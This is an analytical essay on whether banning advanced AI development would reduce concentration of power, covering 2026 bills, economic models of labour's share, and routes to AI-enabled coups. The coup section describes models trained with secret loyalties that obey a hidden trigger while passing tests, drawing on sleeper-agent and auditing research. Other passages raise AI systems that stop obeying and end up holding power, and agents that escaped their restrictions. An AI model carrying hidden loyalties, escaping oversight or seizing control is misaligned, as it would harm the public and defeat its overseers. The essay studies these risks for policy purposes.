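# Would a ban on AI development reduce the concentration of power?

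## What bans on AI development would cover, and what counts as concentrated power

A ban on AI development legally prohibits building some class of AI systems, with no end date unless the law states one. A pause halts development until a set date or until some condition is met. In September 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of cognitive work. The American bill would also pause work on the most capable systems below that level.

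Supporters of these bills mostly fear that people will lose control of such systems. A second argument for a ban is that a few companies, or one government, could keep control of AI and use it to do the work of employees, soldiers and officials, and would then need much less cooperation from everyone else. Sceptics reply that a ban would leave older sources of hierarchy in place, push developers to work in secret or on substitutes, and give great power to whoever enforces it. No country has tried a ban on advanced AI, so nobody can settle the dispute by looking at results. People on both sides also use "ban" and "power" to mean several different things, which makes the dispute more confusing than it needs to be.

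### Power and the things people mistake for it

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations can decide outcomes for many, and others can do little to check or replace them. Both parts of this definition matter. A central bank governor sets interest rates for a whole country, but the legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate and a successor takes over after some years. A warlord may decide for far fewer people, but none of them can remove him. They lack what is usually called countervailing power, which is the ability of workers, voters, courts, rivals or other states to resist those at the top.

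Income inequality is different from concentrated power, though money buys influence and the two often go together. A general on a modest state salary may decide who governs, while a surgeon in the top one per cent of earners decides very little for anyone outside the operating theatre. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Such a fund could spread AI's proceeds widely, but it would spread power only to the extent that its shares carried votes that somebody used, or its payments let people refuse terms they now have to accept.

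Social status, the esteem in which others hold a person, is even more clearly distinct from power. A constitutional monarch holds the highest rank but decides almost nothing, and the official who drafts the rules for a benefits system may have power without any public standing.

Market share looks most like power, partly because economists have a standard measure of how concentrated it is. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. Five firms with 20 per cent each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same index, which is 5 for the first market and about 3.3 for the second. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800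 as highly concentrated, which includes the market with five equal firms.

The index is useful for comparing markets but is a poor measure of who can overrule whom. A firm with 60 per cent of a market that newcomers can easily enter has limited power to dictate terms. Five AI companies with equal shares would score 2,000 even if they all depended on one chip supplier or took orders from one government. The score also depends on how the analyst defines the market, which is hard to do for a technology that competes with office software in some uses and with human labour in others.

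### Level, trend and entrenchment

The level of concentration is how much a small group can decide at a given moment, and the trend is whether that is rising or falling. Entrenchment is how hard it would be for others to reverse the concentration. In late 2026, for example, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats were due to take over both chambers in January, following the November elections. Power was highly concentrated in one party but not deeply entrenched, since voters could take much of it away in a scheduled election.

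A ban could push these quantities in different directions. Suppose three companies supply nearly all the AI in use when a law stops all work on more capable systems. The trend might flatten while the level stayed the same, and the law would then look successful to anyone who measured only the trend. But entrenchment could well rise, because newcomers could no longer displace the three companies by building a better system.

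Power within a country also needs to be assessed separately from power between countries. President Trump was referring to power between countries when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). An American ban that did not bind Chinese laboratories might reduce a few companies' power over Americans while increasing China's power over other countries. There is no obvious way to weigh these effects against each other, and a single verdict on "concentration" would hide the tradeoff.

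### What the proposals would prohibit

The narrowest prominent proposal is a speed limit, not a ban. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published it in an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. The speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed the main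 training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

Parts of the outline come closer to a ban. As Common Dreams reported, the government could block models that it judged unsafe after independent testing, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. But a developer that met the conditions could still build systems of any capability, and Amodei describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, objected that nothing in the plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted a different complaint in June, when Amodei published an earlier set of ideas, which was that strict rules would lock in Anthropic's own lead.

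The next ban in order of breadth would prohibit superintelligence but leave other AI alone. Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced such a bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to lead the effort for an international ban. The bill originates with the campaign group ControlAI, whose founder describes the target as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A court would need a more precise definition. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* says that AI for defence, science and economic competitiveness would carry on. Companies could therefore keep making stronger systems until they reached the threshold for superintelligence. If systems just below that threshold are enough to concentrate power, the ban would come too late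 to prevent it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further because it combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Its sponsors announced it on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligent systems. It also covers some systems short of superintelligence. Casar pointed to a clause against systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call listed as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

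The ban's reach depends on a few words that accounts of the bill report differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In The Standard's account, the system must surpass human abilities across most fields. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. An AI that was only as good as skilled people at most work would fall under the first wording but might escape the second. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI with roughly human-level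 ability across the board. The first wording might therefore forbid a product already on sale, while the second would probably allow it unless another clause applied.

The pause has a more measurable boundary. It applies to systems whose training used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that the head of a new federal department would adjust each year. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about twelve days to do that much work. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adjust through further training) a covered system, and developers could not release any that were not yet on the market. Models already on the market could apparently stay there unchanged. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, and after that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.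 A president who left the posts empty out of dislike for the law would therefore prolong the pause, perhaps by years.

A treaty could reach further, since it would bind more than one country. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted such an agreement in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of compute, or processing power, that anyone may use to train a system. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Most proposals lack this second restriction. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a cap on compute alone becomes less effective over time. People could still use current AI applications. The agreement is meant to last only until development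 can go ahead safely, which makes it a pause in the strict sense, though that condition might never be met.

Irreplaceable, an American advocacy group, began a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. This halt is also intended as a pause. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that it would give Congress time to write good legislation (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

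All of these measures leave most present-day AI running. The broadest halt would cover use as well as development, so companies would have to switch off deployed systems and customers would have to work without them. Sanders and Casar's bill goes a small way toward this by forbidding the deployment of superintelligence and providing for its destruction. Unlike a ban on development, a general halt on use would take away the advantages that owners of existing AI already have. It would also have to be enforced against millions of users instead of a few dozen developers.

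Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Their bill is often discussed alongside bans on AI development, but it would restrict an input to development rather than development itself. Developers could still train new systems on the computers they have, and the moratorium would hurt a company with plenty of data centres less than one that had yet to build any.

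### Who gives concentrated power as a reason

Sanders openly cites concentrated power as a reason for a ban. In his office's 3 September release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and said that the people of the world must determine it. The release gives much more space to loss of control, citing agents that escaped their restrictions and companies that admit they do not fully understand what they are building. When he presented the finished bill three weeks later, Sanders told AP that he worried about an intelligence that could act independently of human control. He also mentioned danger to democratic institutions, which could come from either concentrated power or loss of control. Casar's stated reasons concern systems too powerful to control and the threat they pose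 to Americans' security, freedom and lives.

ControlAI's case for the British bill is almost entirely about loss of control. Miotti writes that superintelligent swarms could overpower governments, but in that scenario the machines end up in charge, not a person or company. Scher and colleagues cite extinction, misuse by malicious actors and instability between states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on slowing down, Amodei named loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. His concern about power counts against a halt, since one of his reasons for rejecting one is that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

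A legislator who fears loss of control will write rules about capability and dangerous behaviour, and these apply regardless of who owns the system. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, is the same for a start-up and for the largest company in the world. Fear of losing control and fear of concentrated power can even call for opposite remedies. If engineers learned to make a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner, most of the case for a ban based on loss of control would disappear. For someone worried about concentrated power, this would be close to the worst outcome, because the owner would have an immensely capable workforce that never refuses an order.

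### Where the bills stand

No American ban was close to passing in December 2026. In early November, S. 5493 was still in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 was still in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day.

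AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus about which ideas could make it into a final law. The leading ones were milder than a ban: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, and transparency rules. Trump has resisted restrictions on the industry and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Amodei's outline had not become a bill. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

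By mid-September, more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties had called on Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the bill Sobel introduced, which suggests that the government did not yet support it. When Scher and colleagues published their treaty, they conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

### When a prohibition creates a monopoly

A law that forbids everyone except one state project to build advanced AI literally meets the definition of a ban, because companies, universities and private citizens would all face a prohibition with no end date. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a loose precedent. It outlawed private ownership of the materials used in nuclear weapons and reactors, and gave control of them to a single federal commission.

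A law that banned AI development by everyone except the government would concentrate power further. Development would continue, and the government would have no domestic competitors. It would gain whatever advantage the technology offers, on top of its existing powers over police, taxes and the army. It is more accurate to call this a monopoly and to keep the word "ban" for a prohibition that binds everyone in its territory, including the government. A ban with an exemption for military research would fall between the two, and its effect on power would depend largely on the work done under the exemption.

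In a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the programmer and researcher Jeremy Howard argued that if the aim is to slow AI's improvement of itself, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else keeps access. He accused Anthropic of doing the reverse, and so of widening an imbalance of power. Howard did not want a slowdown, but his observation applies to any restriction, since who is exempt can matter more than how strict the rule is.

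The same reasoning applies between countries, because a national ban exempts every other country. This is presumably why each of the proposed bans comes with a call for an international agreement, and why, as Casar acknowledged, some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without one.

### The right comparison

People tend to judge a ban by asking whether power is more concentrated after it than before. That is the wrong test. Other causes go on operating in the meantime, and they may raise concentration whether or not a ban exists. What matters is the difference between the world with the ban and the world that would have come about without it. The net effect has three parts:

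*net reduction = concentration prevented − concentration that reappears − concentration that enforcement creates*

A ban on AI development lowers the concentration of power only if the concentration that openly developed AI would have added is greater than the concentration that returns in other ways plus the new power of the ban's enforcers. Concentration can return through covert development, meaning work hidden from the enforcers, or through substitution, meaning pursuing the same advantage by means the ban does not cover.

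An invented example shows the arithmetic. Put concentration on a scale from 0 to 100, with today at 40, and look ten years ahead.

| | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Level today | 40 | 40 |
| Added by causes older than AI | 10 | 10 |
| Added by openly developed AI | 25 | 5 |
| Added by covert development and substitutes | 0 | 6 |
| Added by enforcement | 0 | 5 |
| Level in ten years | 75 | 66 |

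The ban prevents 20 points of concentration, but 6 reappear and enforcement adds 5, so the net reduction is 9, from 75 to 66. An observer who compared the result with today's level of 40 would see a rise and conclude that the ban had failed. If the older causes added 20 points instead of 10, the totals would be 85 without the ban and 76 with it, and the difference would still be 9. A surviving driver, a cause of concentration that still operates after the ban takes effect, does not count against the ban if it is equally strong with or without it. It does affect how much hierarchy people live under, and 76 may be intolerable even though it is lower than 85.

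Nobody can measure concentration on such a scale, and the sum oversimplifies. The older causes may change in size once a ban is in force. For instance, someone very wealthy might pay for a hidden laboratory, and then a cause that seemed to cancel out would make the second term larger. The column without a ban is also less certain than it looks, because the alternative to a ban would probably include some rules. These might be Amodei's waiting periods, state laws, or the voluntary accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September. The more those measures would restrain concentration by themselves, the less concentration a ban would prevent.

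## How advanced AI could concentrate power, and what a ban would prevent

A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce something worth taxing. A company's owners need employees. These people can strike, resign, leak documents or quietly do a job badly, and this limits what those at the top can get away with. The best argument for a ban as a remedy for concentrated power starts here:

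1. Rulers and owners now need the cooperation of many people.
2. AI that could do those people's work would remove that need.
3. A ban would stop anyone from building such AI.
4. A ban would therefore preserve a check on power.

The argument assumes that the AI obeys somebody. Its conclusion is modest, since a ban would at most keep a check that already exists.

### Why rulers and owners need other people

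In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Their coup failed within three days, in part because the commanders of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this dependence on people's cooperation more generally. People influence states and economies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because states and economies cannot run without them. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that governments funded schools and gave more people the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. It also argues that the influence people have from being needed may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

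One serious objection is that people can be indispensable and still have almost no say. Plantation owners depended entirely on slave labour. It may also achieve nothing if only a few people refuse. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the party replaced him and the army cleared the city in June. Being needed gives people power only if enough of them can withhold their work at the same time, and harsh regimes work hard to prevent that.

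The reply is that even a weak check limits what rulers can do. A totalitarian state still has to find people to staff its police, and it cannot treat all of them as enemies. Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and so need less from their citizens. Their governments tend to answer less to the public, and they can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This evidence is suggestive at best. Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Dependence on citizens seems to help restrain rulers, but how much varies a lot between countries, so a ban would preserve a substantial check in some places and very little in others.

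### Soldiers, officials and secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might use AI to take over a state. The group could combine them.

One way AI could concentrate power is by replacing people with systems that obey the leader. A government might automate supply, then intelligence analysis, then drones and parts of the civil service, each time because the machines are cheaper or better. Kulveit and colleagues add that such systems would also appeal to leaders because they would not build up independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Fewer human staff would remain, and the leader could pick them for loyalty. Eventually he could order the arrest of the opposition or the cancellation of an election, and nobody would be in a position to stop him by refusing. He need not have planned this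 when the automation began.

Someone could also gain power by building a secret loyalty into a system that other people then adopt. A person with access to the training process, perhaps a company executive or a foreign agent, trains a model to serve them when a certain signal appears and to behave normally otherwise, so it passes its tests. If developers use the model to help build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and a defence ministry might eventually put one of those successors in charge of weapons.

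Experiments support parts of this story. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. However, a model with a crude trigger planted by researchers is very different from one that conspires for a particular person. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave four teams a model with a concealed aim, and three found the aim. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it questions. A government that bought a model without insisting on such access might be in the fourth team's position.

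In the last route, a company or government develops a model far better than anyone else's, keeps it for itself, and uses many copies to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons. This can happen even if the AI itself is not deceptive. Outsiders have no comparable system to defend themselves with, and they may not even know the model exists.

The best objection to this argument is that AI does not have to obey unlawful orders. Developers could train systems to refuse them, and an army of machines that all refused would be a stronger check on power than an army of conscripts who might obey out of fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves favour rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of powerful capabilities.

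This would be an alternative to a ban, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Soldiers in a human army judge for themselves, so a plotter has to win over or replace many of them. If every machine runs the same model, one successful change to that model gives the plotter the whole army. The safeguard therefore depends on someone outside the leader's control being able to inspect the training and stop it. A country with strong courts and legislatures might manage this. It would be much harder in countries where the head of state controls the inspectors, which are also the countries where the danger is greatest.

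Someone who used AI systems to seize power might also misjudge them. If the systems stopped obeying after he had used them to remove everyone who could resist, he would have no way to resist them himself. Power would then end up with the AI systems, which does little to weaken the case for a ban.

Nobody has yet taken over a state by any of these three routes, and no one can reliably estimate how likely this is. The first route seems the most likely to begin by accident, because each step has an ordinary justification.

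### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a process that needs no conspiracy. Firms hand more and more decisions to AI because those that don't lose business to competitors that do. Wages become a smaller share of the economy, and the state comes to rely on taxes from AI profits. It then has less reason to educate its citizens, or to fear that they might withhold labor or taxes. Companies spend some of their gains on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Governments face similar pressure from each other, because a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that does not.

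In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably and still vote, but their decisions have less and less effect. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because automated activity makes land and energy too expensive for them.

This process would not necessarily concentrate power in a few people. Owners and heads of government might gain power at first, but Kulveit and colleagues also think much of it could pass to AI systems that move too fast for anyone to supervise. The public would lose influence in either case, but an identifiable group would gain it only if power stayed with the owners and heads of government.

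Voters could try to prevent this by taxing AI profits and requiring humans in important posts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce each other, so the economic change would weaken the political means people would use to resist it. That is possible, and each step is plausible, but so far there is little measurement of how strong each effect is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

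A ban is more useful against gradual disempowerment than against coups, which have more targeted safeguards. Auditors can check AI systems for secret loyalties, and a legislature can keep a general from sole command of the drones. Gradual disempowerment has no plotter to catch, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. A ban may be a crude response, but it would try to slow the technology that causes the problem.

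### When a lead grows by itself

The danger from exclusive access depends on how far ahead one developer can get. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these trends increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year, and improvements made after the initial training add perhaps another factor of three. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI can do researchers' work, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

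Faster progress would make a lead of the same length worth more. At ten times the usual pace, a developer six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of ordinary progress. Five years has sometimes been a large advantage in weapons technology. For example, the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union.

The lead might also grow. Suppose each developer's own AI does its research, so the developer's capability, *A*, improves at a rate of *A*ᵖ. Suppose also that the leader starts at *A* = 2 and the follower at *A* = 1.

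- If *p* = 0.5, the leader is only 1.14 times as capable as the follower after 10 units of time. Progress gets harder, and the follower nearly catches up.
- If *p* = 1, the leader stays exactly twice as capable.
- If *p* = 2, the leader is six times as capable after just 0.4 units of time, with a score of 10 against 1.67.

So a lead widens in proportion only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the size of the gain. Nobody knows whether that will hold for long. Good ideas may become harder to find, and experiments still need scarce chips. The model also leaves out imitation, which is probably the best reason to doubt a runaway lead. Rivals can hire away staff, copy published methods and learn from the leader's products, though this works less well when the leader keeps its best AI system secret.

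A ban would remove this mechanism if it stopped the leader as well as everyone else. A narrower rule might have much of the same effect. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's outline restricts the step in which a new model helps build its successor, which would slow the feedback but not end it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making sure that many parties keep access to frontier AI. If they are right that this is feasible, a ban is not the only way to deal with a compounding lead.

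### What happens to labour's share of income

The economic side of the argument has the advantage that some of it can be written down exactly. Economists often describe production with the following formula, in which *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software) and *L* is labour:

*Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)*

The number *a* sets how much weight capital has, and *r* sets how easily capital can substitute for labour. Economists usually measure this ease of substitution by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *r*). If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

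Now suppose that competition pays workers and owners what one more unit of labour or capital adds to output. Then:

*labour's share ÷ capital's share = ((1 − a)/a) × (L/K)ʳ*

With *a* = 0.4 and one unit of capital per unit of labour, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Workers receive 60 per cent of income, close to the figure Kulveit and colleagues give for the United States. The table shows what happens as capital accumulates.

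| Elasticity of substitution | Labour's share at K/L = 1 | At K/L = 10 | At K/L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 32% | 13% |

With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5. A hundredfold rise in capital per worker then multiplies the ratio of labour's income to capital's by (1/100)^0.5, or 0.1, which lowers it from 1.5 to 0.15. Labour's share falls to 0.15/1.15, or about 13 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, so the same rise in capital multiplies the ratio by 100, to 150. Labour's share rises to about 99 per cent because machines need people to run them, and adding machines makes people scarcer relative to machines and therefore more valuable.

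Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income shrinks. In the case with elasticity 2, output rises about 21-fold and the wage rises 4.6-fold, but workers lose leverage. If they all went on strike when there was one unit of capital per worker, the owners would lose 60 per cent of their income. With a hundred units, the owners would lose only 13 per cent and might well decide to wait. This is the economic version of the claim that AI could remove the need for cooperation. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, a strike would stop production no matter how many machines the owners had.

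The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought this issue to a wide audience in December 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Thomas Piketty had argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have complemented each other. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But they expect advanced AI and robotics to change this, so that nearly all income eventually goes to owners of capital. Piketty had also suggested, in *On the Elasticity of Capital-Labor Substitution*, that robots might make this substitution easier in future.

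Ownership is much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest the income Gini might reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63. If the rich also save more and can invest in private companies that others can't, inequality would keep growing.

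High inequality could also become permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that once AI founds companies as well as staffing them, people will no longer be able to move up the wealth rankings by starting a business. If everyone gets equally good investment advice, every fortune will grow at the same rate and the rankings will stay fixed. Poor countries might also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. Trammell and Patel note that these countries have tended to catch up by giving their workers better equipment, which would bring little benefit if equipment no longer needed workers.

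### How far the economic argument holds

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but rejects the inference that it will therefore reach 100 per cent. Capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always covers both its annual loss of value and the compensation savers require for delaying spending. AI hardware loses value quickly because the technology improves so fast, so accumulation could stop while labour still matters.

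In the example with elasticity 2, a modest change in how fast capital loses value determines whether labour's share becomes negligible or falls by a little under half. If one unit of capital and one of labour together produce one unit of output a year, an extra unit of capital always yields at least 0.16 units a year, however much capital there already is. If savers demand a 4 per cent return and capital loses 10 per cent of its value a year, capital must yield 14 per cent. That is below the 16 per cent minimum, so accumulation never stops. If capital loses 20 per cent a year, it must yield 24 per cent, and accumulation stops at nine units of capital per worker, with labour's share at one third.

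Even full automation might leave some work for people. Trammell's follow-up, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), considers goods that people value because a human provides them, such as live music. As machine-made goods become abundant, an extra one is worth almost nothing, and people could end up spending most of their money on each other's performances. Trammell still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, because live performance takes up time that people might prefer to spend on better machine-made entertainment, and because some other goods will stay scarce. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP today. Labour's share may not matter much for the question of power. Even if a society spent half its income on musicians, a musicians' strike would not stop the government from using its automated army.

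Ben Thompson raised a different objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same. That seems a fair criticism of any forecast about who will own what in 2150. But it does little to ease concerns about power, because if property rights stopped counting, control would presumably go to whoever commanded the machines and weapons.

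Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, not a ban on AI. They think redistribution could become easier in a democracy because high pay would no longer be needed to encourage hard work. But the tax, like a ban, would need global agreement, because capital can move to any country that declines to join, and under full automation that country might outgrow the others and ignore their sanctions. Governments that could not agree on a global ban would probably struggle to agree on a global capital tax too. Albrecht adds that while labour still matters, taxing capital lowers investment and so hurts workers.

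A ban would protect labour's share of income only if it kept machines from becoming close substitutes for people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would have stayed below 1 anyway, capital accumulation would raise labour's share without a ban. If existing AI is enough to push the elasticity well above 1 once firms have learned to use it, a ban would come too late. The case for a ban on these grounds therefore depends on the range in between, where only systems not yet built would push the elasticity that high. Historical estimates cannot show how wide that range is, because they come from decades when no machine could do most office work.

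### Which systems a ban would have to stop

AI could concentrate power before it reaches superintelligence, because a machine doesn't need superhuman ability to replace an official who processes benefit claims or a soldier who guards a ministry. The British bill, which is limited to superintelligence, might allow AI that is as good as skilled people at most work. That is roughly the level needed to make it easier to substitute capital for labor and to staff an obedient bureaucracy. The "match or exceed" wording in Sanders and Casar's summary would come closer to the right threshold, but it might not cover a system that was excellent at controlling drones and poor at everything else.

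Supporters can reply that even a ban limited to the strongest systems would stop a leader from building up an overwhelming advantage in research, and would keep the most dangerous planning and weapons-design abilities out of everyone's hands. They are right, but a ban on superintelligence would do more to prevent exclusive access and compounding leads than to prevent the slow replacement of workers and soldiers. Someone who mainly fears that replacement needs a much broader ban, including limits on military use, and would have to accept that people lose more of AI's benefits.

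### Could AI spread power instead?

Even if a ban kept machines from replacing people, it could still reduce the public's power on balance by taking away the affordable expertise that AI can provide. Expertise is expensive, and those who can afford it have an advantage. A large landlord has lawyers, while a tenant usually does not. A ministry has analysts to defend its budget, while the local newspaper may have one reporter to examine it. Training a frontier model is expensive, but running it for one more user costs little, so a company can sell the tenant much the same legal help that it sells the landlord.

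Some evidence suggests that AI helps less skilled workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. The agents solved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. The results were less hopeful in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. The average effect was close to zero, because businesses that were already doing well improved and struggling ones did worse. Both studies used much weaker systems than those available now, and neither measured power. A support agent who works faster does not necessarily have more say over her employer, and may be easier to replace.

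Power often depends on how one side's effort compares with the other's. Suppose a tenant can put 1 unit of legal effort into a dispute and a landlord 9, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The tenant has a 10 per cent chance. If AI makes both sides ten times as effective, their efforts become 10 and 90, and the tenant's chance is still 10 per cent. If AI gives each side 10 extra units, their efforts become 11 and 19, and the tenant's chance rises to about 37 per cent. Cheap AI therefore helps the weaker side when it adds a similar amount to both sides' effort, but makes no difference when it multiplies both by the same factor.

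Trammell's analysis of contests in the Forethought essay suggests that AI could help the weaker side in some contests and the stronger side in others. In a lawsuit, extra effort may eventually become useless, because both sides have found every good argument and the merits decide the case. AI would then favour the weaker side. In a war, the side with more machines may win almost every time once the forces are large enough, so cheap AI would help whoever could buy the most. If this is right, widely available AI could make courts, markets and public debate more equal while making armed force less so. The second effect may matter more, since armed force can override the other three.

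Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work. Power can come from being necessary for production, but also from being "sufficient for destruction", and AI may give many more people destructive abilities. They acknowledge that threatening to release a virus is currently illegal, and hope for some arrangement that gives people enough leverage to demand a say without endangering everyone. An arrangement that is both effective and safe is hard to imagine. Unlike a strike, which does harm but can be called off the next day, a released virus cannot be recalled. A government facing millions of people with such abilities would also have a strong reason to watch them all.

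In an opinion piece for Asia Times, Derek Levine agrees that concentrated control is the most serious danger from AI, but he opposes slowing development. He wants real competition between AI systems, more transparency and better public education. He offers no evidence that competition would last, and it might not, for example if one developer's lead compounds. But his argument does identify a drawback of a ban, which is that the tenant and the reporter might keep today's assistants but would lose whatever help later ones could have given them. The size of that loss depends on who would have had access to the later systems, and the companies that build them are free to keep the best for themselves.

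## Causes of hierarchy that do not depend on AI

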